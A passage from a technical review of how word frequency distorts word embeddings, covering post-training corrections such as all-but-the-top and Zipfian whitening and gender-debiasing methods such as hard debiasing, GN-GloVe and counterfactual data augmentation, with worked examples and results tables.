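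The weighting corrects for frequency less than it appears to. Li and colleagues estimate the factor from 128 passages, so a word found in all of them has a factor of 1 and a word found in only one has a factor of 5.2. But "the" occurs about 15 times in a passage of 256 words, so each occurrence gets a weight of 15 before rescaling, while a rare word that occurs once gets 5.2. The method gives more weight to words that a passage repeats, including some of the most common words in the language.

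### Rebalancing the text

Researchers can also change the frequencies in the text itself. To compare two social groups, Valentini and colleagues suggest duplicating random documents until the groups' words are equally common. This would give a rare word more updates, but the copies contain no new contexts, so any words missing from its neighbours by chance would still be missing. Deleting text avoids treating copies as new evidence, but making "he" as rare as "she" in Wikipedia would mean discarding about 70% of the occurrences of "he".

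In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), researchers trained language models to compare named things. They made the names' frequencies either naturally uneven or equal, separately in the natural text and in the practice examples for the task. When the natural text was uneven, models strongly favoured the more common name early in training, even if the practice examples were balanced. This preference weakened as training continued but never disappeared.

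But equal frequencies aren't always better. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on facts about individual people. Learning began with a plateau, which was shorter when a few people appeared very often. After that, models learned fastest when everyone appeared equally often. The best fixed mix was more uneven when there were more facts or less training time. Changing the mix during training gave both a short plateau and fast learning afterwards.

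Some tasks also benefit from word frequency information. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) trained static vectors to represent whole sentences when combined. Training shortened the vectors of frequent words and raised the correlation between vector length and frequency rank from 0.39 to 0.49. Other methods try to weaken the link with frequency, but here it helps because shorter vectors keep words like "the" from dominating the sentence.

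## What can be corrected after training?

Retraining requires the original corpus and, for a language model, a great deal of computing power. Most researchers download vectors that someone else has trained, so they can only adjust the finished vectors. The usual methods find a component that all the vectors share, such as their mean or a few dominant directions, and remove or shrink it.

### Deleting what all the vectors share

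Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined six sets of static vectors, including word2vec and GloVe. In every set the average vector was long, at roughly a quarter to half the typical length of a word's own vector. After they subtracted it, much of the remaining variation lay in about 8 of the 300 directions. When they plotted words along the top two directions, frequency changed visibly across the plot, though they gave no correlation. Their correction has three steps:

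1. Average the vectors of the whole vocabulary, counting each word once, and subtract this average from every vector.
2. Use principal component analysis to rank the directions by how much the vectors vary along them.
3. Delete each vector's component along the top D directions.

If ṽ(w) is the vector after step 1 and u₁ to u_D are the top directions, the corrected vector is

v′(w) = ṽ(w) − (u₁ · ṽ(w)) u₁ − … − (u_D · ṽ(w)) u_D

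The original paper has the uncentred vector inside the brackets, which would put a constant back into every word vector. *Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (Raunak, Gupta and Metze, 2019) restates the method with the centred vector, as here.

The justification comes from the random-walk model, in which the total Z(c), the sum of e^(c · v(w)) over all words, should be the same for every topic vector c. Expanding the exponential gives

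Z(c) ≈ number of words + c · (sum of the vectors) + ½ × (sum of the squared dot products)

The middle term is zero when the vectors average to zero, and subtracting the average vector from each one achieves this exactly. The last term is the same for every c of length 1 when the vectors vary equally in all directions, and removing the directions in which they vary most brings them closer to this.

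GloVe gained much more than word2vec. Its correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, rose from 46.4 to 52.0 on a set of rare words and from 40.8 to 45.0 on SimLex, while most of word2vec's gains were about a point or less. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across all seven word-similarity sets, but GloVe's score on RG-65, the smallest, fell from 77.0 to 74.4. Analogy scores improved by only about half a point or less, probably because solving an analogy involves subtracting one vector from another, which already cancels whatever the two share.

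Sentence classifiers also did better with the corrected vectors in most of 40 comparisons. But Mu and Viswanath let D vary from 0 to 4 and reported the best result, so some of that gain may come from the choice of D.

There is no reliable way to choose D, the number of directions to delete. Mu and Viswanath suggest about one for every 100 dimensions, and used 3 for word2vec and 2 for GloVe. Raunak and colleagues deleted 7 from a different set of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, because 7 directions stood out in their plot. They warn that deleting too few leaves dominant directions in place, while deleting too many discards useful information. When they compressed the corrected vectors to 150 dimensions, a few directions dominated again, so they repeated the procedure. This is expected, because deleting the strongest directions leaves the next strongest as the largest, and dropping the weakest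 raises their share of the total variance.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales directions instead of deleting them, so it doesn't require choosing D, the number of directions to delete. Uniform whitening, the usual version, subtracts the average vector, finds the principal directions, and divides each vector's component along each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. The resulting components are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

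This treats "the" and "isotropy" as equally important when computing the average and the standard deviations. Yokoi and colleagues weight every word by its frequency instead, and call the result Zipfian whitening. If p(w) is the word's share of running text, the steps are:

1. Compute the weighted average, the sum of p(w) × v(w) over all words, and subtract it from every vector.
2. Multiply each centred vector by √p(w) and stack the results as the rows of a table. Singular value decomposition of this table gives the principal directions and a size, σ, for each.
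3. Go back to the centred vectors from step 1, and divide each one's component along a direction by that direction's σ.

Each row is multiplied by √p(w) because variance involves squares, so the row's contribution is proportional to p(w). Common words therefore largely determine both the centre and the scale.

### Four words, six results

Suppose word vectors have two dimensions, the first for frequency and the second for topic, with vehicles at 1 and water at −1. "Car" is (4, 1), "water" is (4, −1), "automobile" is (1, 1) and "aquifer" is (1, −1). A good correction should place "car" nearer to "automobile" than to "water". For the frequency-weighted methods, suppose "car" and "water" each make up 40% of the text and the other two words 10% each.

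| Correction | Cosine of "car" and "water" | Cosine of "car" and "automobile" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Subtract the plain average | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Also delete the top direction | −1 | 1 |
| Uniform whitening | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the weighted average | −0.47 | −0.15 |
| Zipfian whitening | −0.6 | 0 |

Without correction, "car" is slightly closer to "water" because both words are common. Subtracting the plain average, (2.5, 0), makes this worse. Common words then have a first coordinate of 1.5 and rare words −1.5, so frequency puts them on opposite sides of the origin.

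Deleting the top direction solves the problem completely here, but only because frequency varies more than topic. If the topic values were 2 and −2, topic would be the top direction, and the method would delete it instead. "Car" would then have a cosine of 1 with "water" and −1 with "automobile".

Uniform whitening divides the first coordinate by its standard deviation, 1.5. Frequency and topic then have equal weight, and the two cosines are equal. Real vectors have hundreds of directions, so a single frequency direction would have far less influence after whitening than it does in this example.

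The weighted average is (3.4, 0), much closer to the common words. Subtracting it leaves the common words with a first coordinate of 0.6 and the rare words with −2.4. The weighted standard deviation of that coordinate is 1.2, so Zipfian whitening turns "car" into (0.5, 1) and "automobile" into (−2, 1). "Automobile" is now the closer of the two words to "car". The rare words' vectors are also twice as long as the common words' vectors (2.24 versus 1.12).

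### Common words in sentence averages

The extra length matters when someone represents a sentence by averaging its words' vectors, since longer vectors count for more. An older method achieves something similar directly. In 2017 Arora, Liang and Ma proposed smooth inverse frequency (SIF), which multiplies each word's vector by

a / (a + p(w))

before averaging, usually with a = 0.001. "The" gets a weight of 0.017, a word that makes up one in every thousand gets 0.5, and "isotropy" gets almost exactly 1. The method then deletes the top direction of the resulting sentence vectors. Mu and Viswanath point out that this direction depends on the dataset: for a set of headlines it may record what news stories have in common, whereas their own directions come from the whole vocabulary.

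SIF's weights change the length of a word's vector without changing its direction, so they can improve comparisons between sentences but have no effect on the cosine between two words.

Yokoi and colleagues compared these methods on STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. They summed each sentence's word vectors, took the cosine between the two sums, and measured how closely the ranking of pairs by cosine matched the ranking by human ratings.

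| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Subtract the plain average | 45.17 | 55.85 |
| All-but-the-top | 54.28 | 56.98 |
| Uniform whitening | 52.21 | 56.03 |
| Subtract the weighted average | 52.25 | 58.84 |
| SIF, with the top direction deleted | 58.70 | 63.04 |
| Zipfian whitening | 66.92 | 66.50 |

As in the four-word example, subtracting the plain average made the scores slightly worse. For GloVe, subtracting only the weighted average did as well as full uniform whitening. Zipfian whitening also had the highest average score for GloVe over seven sentence benchmarks, at 67.75 against 62.30 for SIF. But SIF scored higher for GloVe on the 2012 benchmark, at 60.23 against 57.76, which contradicts the paper's statement that Zipfian whitening outperforms the baselines across all models and tasks.

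These tests used word frequencies from Wikipedia. When the team took them from the test sentences instead, GloVe's score on STS-B rose to 71.60. This method suits comparing texts in a fixed collection, but not publishing one set of vectors for every use.

### Length or direction?

For GloVe on STS-B, vector lengths account for about two thirds of the advantage of Zipfian over uniform whitening, and directions account for the rest. Yokoi and colleagues whitened the vectors uniformly, then gave each one the length it would have had after Zipfian whitening. Measured by ordinary correlation, the score was 53.22 with uniform whitening, 64.83 with the changed lengths, and 70.22 with full Zipfian whitening.

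Cosine similarity between single words ignores vector length, and on this task Zipfian whitening loses its advantage over uniform whitening. On WordSim-353, GloVe scored 78.70 without correction, 80.90 with Zipfian whitening and 82.31 with uniform whitening. On MEN, a set of 3,000 pairs, Zipfian whitening scored 83.97 and uniform whitening 84.35. Yokoi and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which they consider unrepresentative of natural language because, for instance, WordSim-353 includes only about 200 ratings for pairs of common nouns. They may be right, but these results don't favour frequency weighting, and they are the more relevant ones for social scientists who measure stereotypes by comparing the angles between single words.

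Zipfian whitening also does not make the vectors independent of frequency. Among the 500 most common words in GloVe, it gave rarer words longer vectors. This is the intended effect because rare words are usually more informative about a sentence's subject, though some are not.

Whitening can also amplify noise. If the vectors have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, whitening multiplies their components in that direction by 100, whether those components reflect a subtle difference in meaning or random variation from training. Yokoi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and note that the vectors of rare words are often far from converged even after long training.

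Ordinary whitening of contextual embeddings is already roughly Zipfian, because running text through a model such as BERT produces a vector for every occurrence of a word, so frequent words like "the" carry more weight. Yokoi and colleagues tested whether this matters by dividing each occurrence's weight by the word's frequency, so that every word counted equally. BERT scored 63.75 on STS-B without whitening, 64.91 with ordinary whitening and 60.53 with the equalised version. RoBERTa scored 60.75, 65.59 and 61.31 respectively.

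### Does whitening work by removing frequency?

Sasaki, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *白色化が単語埋め込みに及ぼす効果の検証* ("Testing the effect of whitening on word embeddings") by building a second correction that targets only frequency. Like FRAGE, it trains vectors to fool a classifier that separates common words (here the top 10%) from the rest, but it starts from already trained vectors and penalizes the squared distance between each new vector and the original.

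They then compared four versions of each model on STS-B: unchanged, whitened, with frequency removed, and with frequency removed and then whitened. If the two corrections did different things, applying both should help more than applying one.

Removing frequency bias from static GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens raised the test score by 7.7 points, and whitening them afterwards added little. For BERT and similar contextual models, whitening still brought a large improvement after frequency removal. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the two corrections largely overlap in static vectors, but that whitening also corrects something else in contextual models, possibly the outlier dimensions.

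The overlap is suggestive but could have another cause. Two different corrections can reach the same maximum score on one benchmark, and sentence similarity was the only task tested. Frequency removal also didn't help the word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

The team's preliminary evidence is weaker. They plotted GloVe's top two principal components before and after whitening, and the visible frequency pattern disappeared. But whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the "top two" afterwards are an arbitrary pair of the 300 directions, and frequency could still lie along any of the others.

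Whitening can't erase frequency information, because anyone who knows the average and the scaling factors can recover the original vectors exactly. In the four-word example, the first coordinate after uniform whitening is still 1 for both common words and −1 for both rare ones, so a simple classifier could separate them perfectly. Whitening only reduces frequency's share of the cosine. All-but-the-top does destroy information, because what was in the deleted directions can't be recovered from the corrected vectors.

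None of these studies tested corrections on Valentini and colleagues' shuffled corpus. This would be a more direct test, because a correction that removes frequency distortion should flatten the corpus's similarity heatmaps.

### Whitening before measuring stereotypes

WEAT measures stereotypes by comparing cosines, so any distortion in the cosines affects its results. Ono and colleagues whitened the embeddings of seven models and reran the ten standard WEAT tests on each. The models were GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa with contrastive training.

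They used a variant called zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) whitening. It rotates the vectors so that the principal directions line up with the axes, rescales each axis, and rotates them back:

z = U Λ^(−½) Uᵀ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, the columns of U are the principal directions, and Λ holds the variance along each. Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it moves the vectors less than any other whitening method. But the choice doesn't affect WEAT, because all exact whitening methods give the same vectors up to a rotation, and rotations don't change the cosines WEAT uses.

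For each model, they estimated the average and the variances from up to 100,000 samples, which were vocabulary entries (each counted once) for the static models and sentences for the others. They added 0.001 to every variance so that no direction would be multiplied by a very large factor.

Whitening brought the average cosine between random vectors close to zero in all seven models. It also greatly improved the correlation with human similarity ratings for GPT-2, the most anisotropic model, from 0.263 to 0.620 on WordSim-353. GloVe improved on all three benchmarks. Word2vec, which was already nearly isotropic, got slightly worse on two and slightly better on one. BERT improved on word pairs but fell from 0.633 to 0.578 on sentences.

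Across the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 effects lost significance and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 were on tests that compare European-American and African-American names. The table shows some of the largest changes, with one exception among the race results. An asterisk marks a significant effect.

| Model | What the test compares | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
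| GloVe | White and Black names, pleasantness | 0.95* | 0.24 |
| BERT | White and Black names, pleasantness | 0.55* | −0.30 |
| RoBERTa | White and Black names, pleasantness | 0.48* | 0.60* |
| word2vec | Maths and arts, male and female words | 0.97* | 0.09 |
| BERT | Science and arts, male and female words | 0.48 | 1.15* |
| GPT-2 | Mental and physical illness, temporary and permanent | −0.01 | 1.55* |
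| GPT-2 | Musical instruments and weapons, pleasantness | −0.87 | 1.05* |
| RoBERTa, contrastive | Musical instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.47* | 0.15 |

Whitening may have removed the race effects by correcting for the rarity of Black names, which misled the study of American cities. But Ono and colleagues didn't measure the names' frequencies, and they say the mechanism is unclear. Whitening corrects anisotropy, which in transformers has other causes besides frequency. In two other race tests on GloVe, with fewer names, the effects shrank from 1.32 to 0.81 but stayed significant.

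The size of the original distortion doesn't predict how much the results change. RoBERTa had an average cosine of 0.954 and only one test gained or lost significance, while word2vec had 0.059 and three did. Counting changes in significance is also a coarse measure, because a small shift can move a result across the 5% threshold. In the contrastive BERT, one race effect lost significance when it fell from 0.50 to 0.32. In some other tests, the effect moved by more than 0.5 without crossing the threshold. Including these, 29 of the 70 results changed substantially.

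A larger problem is that there is no true value of the bias to check against. If whitening reduces a stereotype score from 0.95 to 0.24, either number could be nearer to what the text contains. The closest thing to a check is the pair of tests unrelated to social groups. Nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, so a sound measurement should find both associations. Whitening made both appear in GPT-2 and made the instrument association appear in BERT and RoBERTa, but it erased the instrument association from the contrastive RoBERTa. Ono and colleagues see the four new associations as evidence that whitening restores what anisotropy had hidden, but by the same reasoning, the lost one suggests that whitening can also hide a real association.

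Better agreement with similarity ratings is indirect support for whitening. This support is strongest for GPT-2 and weakest for word2vec, where whitening removed three significant stereotypes but slightly lowered two of the three benchmark scores. Ono and colleagues advise reporting raw and whitened scores together, which seems sensible. They did not vary the reference text or the constant 0.001, so it is unclear how much the results depend on either.

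### Is isotropy the right goal?

Whitening assumes that vectors should spread evenly in all directions. Some researchers think this is unnecessary or even harmful, and part of the disagreement is about what people have been measuring.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) argue in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* that the usual measure, the average cosine between random pairs of vectors, does not measure isotropy. If half the vectors point one way along a line and half point the other way, they are as anisotropic as possible, yet their average cosine is about zero. The average cosine mainly detects whether the vectors' mean is far from the origin, so subtracting the mean appears to remove anisotropy. Ono and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting the variance in each direction.

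Rudman and Eickhoff measured isotropy with IsoScore*, which is based on the covariance matrix and ranges from 0, when all the variance lies along one direction, to 1, when it is equal in every direction. They fine-tuned language models with an added loss term that could raise or lower this score. Across three models and nine tasks, lowering isotropy tended to improve performance, and raising it hurt performance in nearly every case.

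Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy conflicts with the clustering that helps simple classifiers. A simple classifier works best when examples with the same label sit close together, far from the others. They derive that isotropy requires every pair of points to be as far apart as possible, including pairs with the same label. To check this, they adjusted sentence and word vectors to suit four labelling tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. As the clusters became tighter, isotropy fell in all four tasks, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

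The conclusion that clusters and isotropy can't coexist is too strong, because the derivation leaves out a normalising term. Uniform whitening puts the four example words at the corners of a square. If each corner held ten near-identical words, the set would still be isotropic and would have four tight clusters. But clusters and isotropy do conflict when there are fewer clusters than dimensions. For example, two clusters that shrink to points vary only along the line between them. Most classification tasks have fewer clusters than dimensions, with a handful of labels and vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

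Direct tests of whitening on classification mostly agree with the critics. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, whitened sentence vectors from eight models and trained a simple classifier on seven datasets. Average accuracy fell for every model:

| Model | Dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.5% | 76.3% |
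| OpenAI's embedding model | 1,536 | 84.5% | 77.3% |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.5% | 66.2% |

Whitening is reversible, so a classifier with unlimited data could undo it and lose no accuracy. The loss must come from learning with limited data, where noise in the amplified weak directions looks as important as the signal. Part of LLaMA's large drop may come from poor variance estimates. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on a dataset of customer reviews with only 3,777 examples, too few to estimate the variance in 4,096 directions. If Forooghi and colleagues computed the variances from each dataset, as their algorithm implies, some would have been zero or close to it.

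Whitening has worked better when the task is to rank pairs by similarity. In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) found that it raised BERT's average score on seven sentence-similarity tests from 62.97 to 67.77, although the score on one of them, SICK, fell from 63.75 to 60.43. Mickus and Attieh suggest that such tasks need finely graded scores and that tight clusters would make the scores jump instead, but they don't have a full theory of why isotropy helps.

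The gain from whitening also depends on the model's training. Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved similarity scores for BERT and LLaMA but not for models further trained to compare sentences. Similarly, Ono and colleagues found that whitening lowered the STS-B scores of both contrastive models. Training a model to make cosines meaningful presumably already scales its directions for that purpose, and whitening discards that scaling.

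Yokoi and colleagues accept isotropy, or evenly spread vectors, as a goal but argue that people have measured it with the wrong weights. They measured the isotropy of raw and corrected versions of GloVe, word2vec and FastText and compared it with results on STS-B. IsoScore, which counts every word equally, had a rank correlation of about zero with performance, while a similar measure that weights words by frequency had a correlation of 0.90 on STS-B and 0.65 on SICK. However, part of the correlation on STS-B comes from Zipfian whitening, which gives vectors a perfect weighted score by construction and also did best on that dataset.

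## Can stereotyped associations be removed from the vectors?

Whitening changes stereotype scores only as a side effect. Other methods target stereotypes directly, aiming, for example, to make the vector for "nurse" no closer to words for one gender than to words for the other. Some edit finished vectors, and others change the training objective or the training text.

### Projecting out the gender direction

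The best-known method is hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016. It starts with vectors of length 1 and the gender direction g, which comes from the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he". The first step, neutralising, applies to every word that isn't gendered by definition. It subtracts the word's component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

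The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". If ν is the average of the two vectors without its component along g, the new vectors are

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Suppose vectors have three dimensions, for gender (positive is female), childcare and old age. "Grandmother" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and "babysit" is (0.28, 0.96, 0). Neutralising "babysit" removes its gender component, 0.28, and rescales the rest to length 1, which gives (0, 1, 0). Equalising changes "grandmother" to (0.61, 0.56, 0.56) and "grandfather" to (−0.61, 0.56, 0.56).

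| Stage | Cosine of "babysit" and "grandmother" | Cosine of "babysit" and "grandfather" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| After neutralising | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| After equalising | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Neutralising alone leaves "babysit" closer to "grandmother", because the grandparents' vectors also differ along the childcare dimension.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gendered words from a vocabulary of about 26,000. A classifier trained on these words extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the Google News vectors, and the method neutralised the rest. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63, so the method probably neutralised some gendered words and missed some neutral ones.

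Crowd workers judged the 150 strongest "she is to x as he is to y" analogies generated before and after debiasing. The share that most workers called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. "He is to doctor as she is to" gave "nurse" before debiasing and "physician" afterwards. Scores on standard similarity and analogy tests changed by less than half a point. However, equalising erases some useful differences between words, such as the legal sense that "grandfather" has in "to grandfather a regulation".

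### Reserving one number for gender

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, trained new vectors instead. Their method, GN-GloVe, confines gender to the last number of each vector. Training minimises GloVe's usual objective plus two penalties. One penalty pushes the last numbers of male words such as "waiter" away from those of female words such as "waitress". The other is the sum, over neutral words, of

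(v · w)²

where w is the rest of the word's vector and v is the average difference between male and female words in those same dimensions. It discourages neutral words from leaning along v.

Users can keep or drop the last number in each GN-GloVe vector, which holds information about gender. Zhao and colleagues consider this an advantage over hard debiasing, because fields such as medicine and social science need that information. They tested how well each set of vectors could identify which of four word pairs differs in gender by definition, as "he" and "she" do. On 40 questions about pairs that weren't used as examples in training GN-GloVe, it was right 75% of the time, ordinary GloVe 57.5% and hard-debiased GloVe 25%. But GN-GloVe reduced the average component of occupation words along the difference between "he" and "she" only from 0.080 to 0.052, while hard debiasing reduced it to 0.019.

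### Swapping gendered words in the text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the corpus. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) added a copy of the training text with gendered words swapped for their counterparts, so "he is a doctor" also appeared as "she is a doctor". Their rules turn "her" into "him" or "his" depending on the grammar, and don't change words that refer to a named person, so "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth".

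One study measured bias in coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to, by comparing how strongly a system linked "he" and "she" to the same occupation. In a system with fixed word vectors, augmenting the training text with gender-swapped copies cut the bias by 66%, hard debiasing of the vectors cut it by 32%, and the two together cut it by 83%, with almost no change in accuracy. The measurement also swaps pronouns, which favours augmentation.

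A second system kept adjusting its word vectors during training. Hard debiasing before training cut the bias by only 15%, and Lu and colleagues infer that the system relearned the associations during training. Debiasing the vectors after training cut the bias by 69% but lowered accuracy by three points. In a language model, debiasing after training raised perplexity from 83 to 1,128, because the rest of the network had adapted to the old vectors.

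Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, found two problems with augmentation. Duplicating the corpus gives almost every word an even number of occurrences, unlike natural text, so they instead swapped the gendered words in a randomly chosen half of the documents. Augmentation also leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, which can strengthen stereotypes. If a passage about Tom says he is a powerful executive, "he" stays the same in the copy and so appears with "executive" twice in the augmented corpus.

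Their solution was to swap names too. Using United States birth records, they paired the 2,500 most common names of each gender, matching them by frequency and by how strongly they indicate gender. Frequency matters because pairing the common "James" with the rare "Sybil" would put "Sybil" mostly in contexts written about men. A separate program distinguished names such as "Rose" and "Mark" from the ordinary words "rose" and "mark".

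Swapping also makes the paired words about equally common. In Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia text, swapping half of the documents would leave about 7.6 million uses each of "he" and "she". This should reduce errors caused by one group's words being more frequent than the other's, though Hall Maudslay and colleagues didn't test for that. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) tests a newer version of augmentation on BERT and GPT-2.

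### Do stereotyped words still cluster together?

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both define bias as a component along a gender direction, and both reduce that component. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the stereotypes survive elsewhere in the vectors. They labelled words male or female by their lean in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, and ran these tests on the debiased vectors:

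- **Clustering.** An algorithm that never saw the labels split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by position. Accuracy is the share of words whose group matched their label, so chance is about 50%.
- **Neighbours.** They counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had a male label, then correlated this count with the word's original lean. They repeated this for professions alone.
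- **Classification.** They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and had it predict the labels of the other 4,000.

| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbours, correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
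| Classification accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

They also repeated three WEAT comparisons, using first names to represent gender. In both sets of debiased vectors, the names were more strongly associated with the stereotyped topics (family or career, arts or maths, arts or science) than expected by chance, although the arts or science result for hard debiasing was borderline (p = 0.047).

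Gender information survives the removal of the gender direction because of second-order association. "Nurse" is close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" because all three share many neighbours, most of them not gendered words, and removing one direction barely changes this. If two words have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and 0.2 with the gender direction, neutralising both changes their cosine to (0.5 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or 0.48. "Nurse" no longer leans toward "she", but it is still close to the other words that did before the change.

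Gonen and Goldberg argue that this matters more than the link to "she". A program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to favour words typical of men's CVs without using an explicitly gendered word.

Even a perfect method might not bring these scores down to chance. The most male words included "rookie" and "training_camp", which belong together because both are about sport. Hall Maudslay and colleagues make a similar point about "engineer" and "car", whose association may have little to do with gender. The tests show that information correlated with gender remains, but not how much of it is stereotype.

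Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied similar tests to their own method. The table compares their method, on Wikipedia, with a version of hard debiasing that equalised the same name pairs. Cluster purity measures how well groups of words match their original labels.

| Method | WEAT, maths and arts | WEAT, science and arts | Reduction in cluster purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 1.51 | – |
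| Hard debiasing with name pairs | −0.46 | −0.42 | 1% |
| Swapping words and names in half the documents | 1.05 | 1.37 | 39% |

Hard debiasing removed the measured WEAT bias but left the clusters almost intact. Swapping gendered words in the training text weakened the clusters much more but left most of the WEAT bias. After swapping, a classifier could still identify the original labels of 88.9% of the words. Swapping changes "she" near "nurse" to "he", but it doesn't change the hospital words near "nurse".

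### Removing a frequency component first

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, suggest that hard debiasing falls short partly because word frequency distorts the gender direction. To test this, they trained GloVe on a billion words, then doubled the sentences containing "boy" and trained it again. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its angles to the other pairs' difference vectors also changed more than the angles among those other vectors. They saw a similar effect with "daughter". The experiment covers only two words, and doubling the sentences also made the words around "boy" more common.

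Their method deletes one more direction before hard debiasing:

1. As in all-but-the-top, subtract the average vector from every word's vector and find the directions of greatest variation.
2. Take the 500 most male and 500 most female words. Delete one of these directions from their vectors, apply hard debiasing, and run the clustering test.
3. Restore the deleted direction and repeat step 2 for each of the others.
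4. Choose the direction whose deletion gave the lowest clustering accuracy, delete it from the whole vocabulary, and apply hard debiasing.

The chosen direction was the second strongest for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and the eighth strongest for word2vec. The table shows clustering accuracy for the most gendered words.

| Vectors | Top 100 words | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
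| GloVe, hard debiasing | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| GloVe, Double-Hard Debias | 51.5% | 55.5% | 59.5% |
| word2vec, hard debiasing | 79.5% | 74.3% | 79.8% |
| word2vec, Double-Hard Debias | 71.0% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because Double-Hard Debias chooses its direction by minimising the same score. On WEAT, a more independent check, it barely improved on hard debiasing. In GloVe, the effect size for the link between gender and career or family was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias, which is still very large. The effect size for science and arts fell from 0.88 to 0.16 after hard debiasing and 0.15 after Double-Hard Debias.

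The coreference results are better. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built the WinoBias test from sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". Each sentence also appears with the opposite pronoun, and the gap in accuracy (F1 score) between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions measures bias. The table gives two teams' measurements of this gap on the harder type of sentence.

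| Vectors | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 15.7 | 19.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender number | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| GloVe, Double-Hard Debias | – | 7.7 |

Double-Hard Debias has the smallest gap between scores on stereotyped sentences and the others, but its lead over the closest rival is smaller than the 8.5-point difference between the two teams' results for GN-GloVe. The teams also disagree on whether hard debiasing or GN-GloVe works better. Part of Double-Hard Debias's improvement came from doing worse on stereotyped sentences, where its score fell by about 12 points while rising by about 10 on the others. On the test's other sentence type, the gap fell from 15.2 to 0.9 and average accuracy rose by ten points.

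It is also unclear whether the deleted direction represents frequency. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that top directions represent frequency, but they choose the direction by its effect on gender clusters and never report its correlation with frequency. The deleted direction could be a second one that carries gender information, and the method would then work for a different reason.

### From vectors to decisions

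Lowering a bias score matters to users only if it changes how the system treats people. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with bias in working systems across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of score had been measuring different biases. When they matched the words used in both, they found moderate to high correlations for some systems and almost none for others. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also used one measure throughout and found that a language model's biases can carry over to tasks users give it through prompts.

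Experiments that change a model give more direct evidence. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who has trouble repaying loans. In Llama 3.1, the gap fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then trained the models to make predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, though often only slightly. Llama predicted high earnings more often for men than for women, and the change narrowed that gap only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points.

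*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports much larger effects from a method close to hard debiasing. The researchers gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. Models instructed to avoid bias were nearly fair in simple tests, but adding details such as a company's name and culture made interview rates differ by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. This is the opposite of what WEAT results for white and Black names would suggest, so an association in text doesn't reliably predict even which group a decision will favour.

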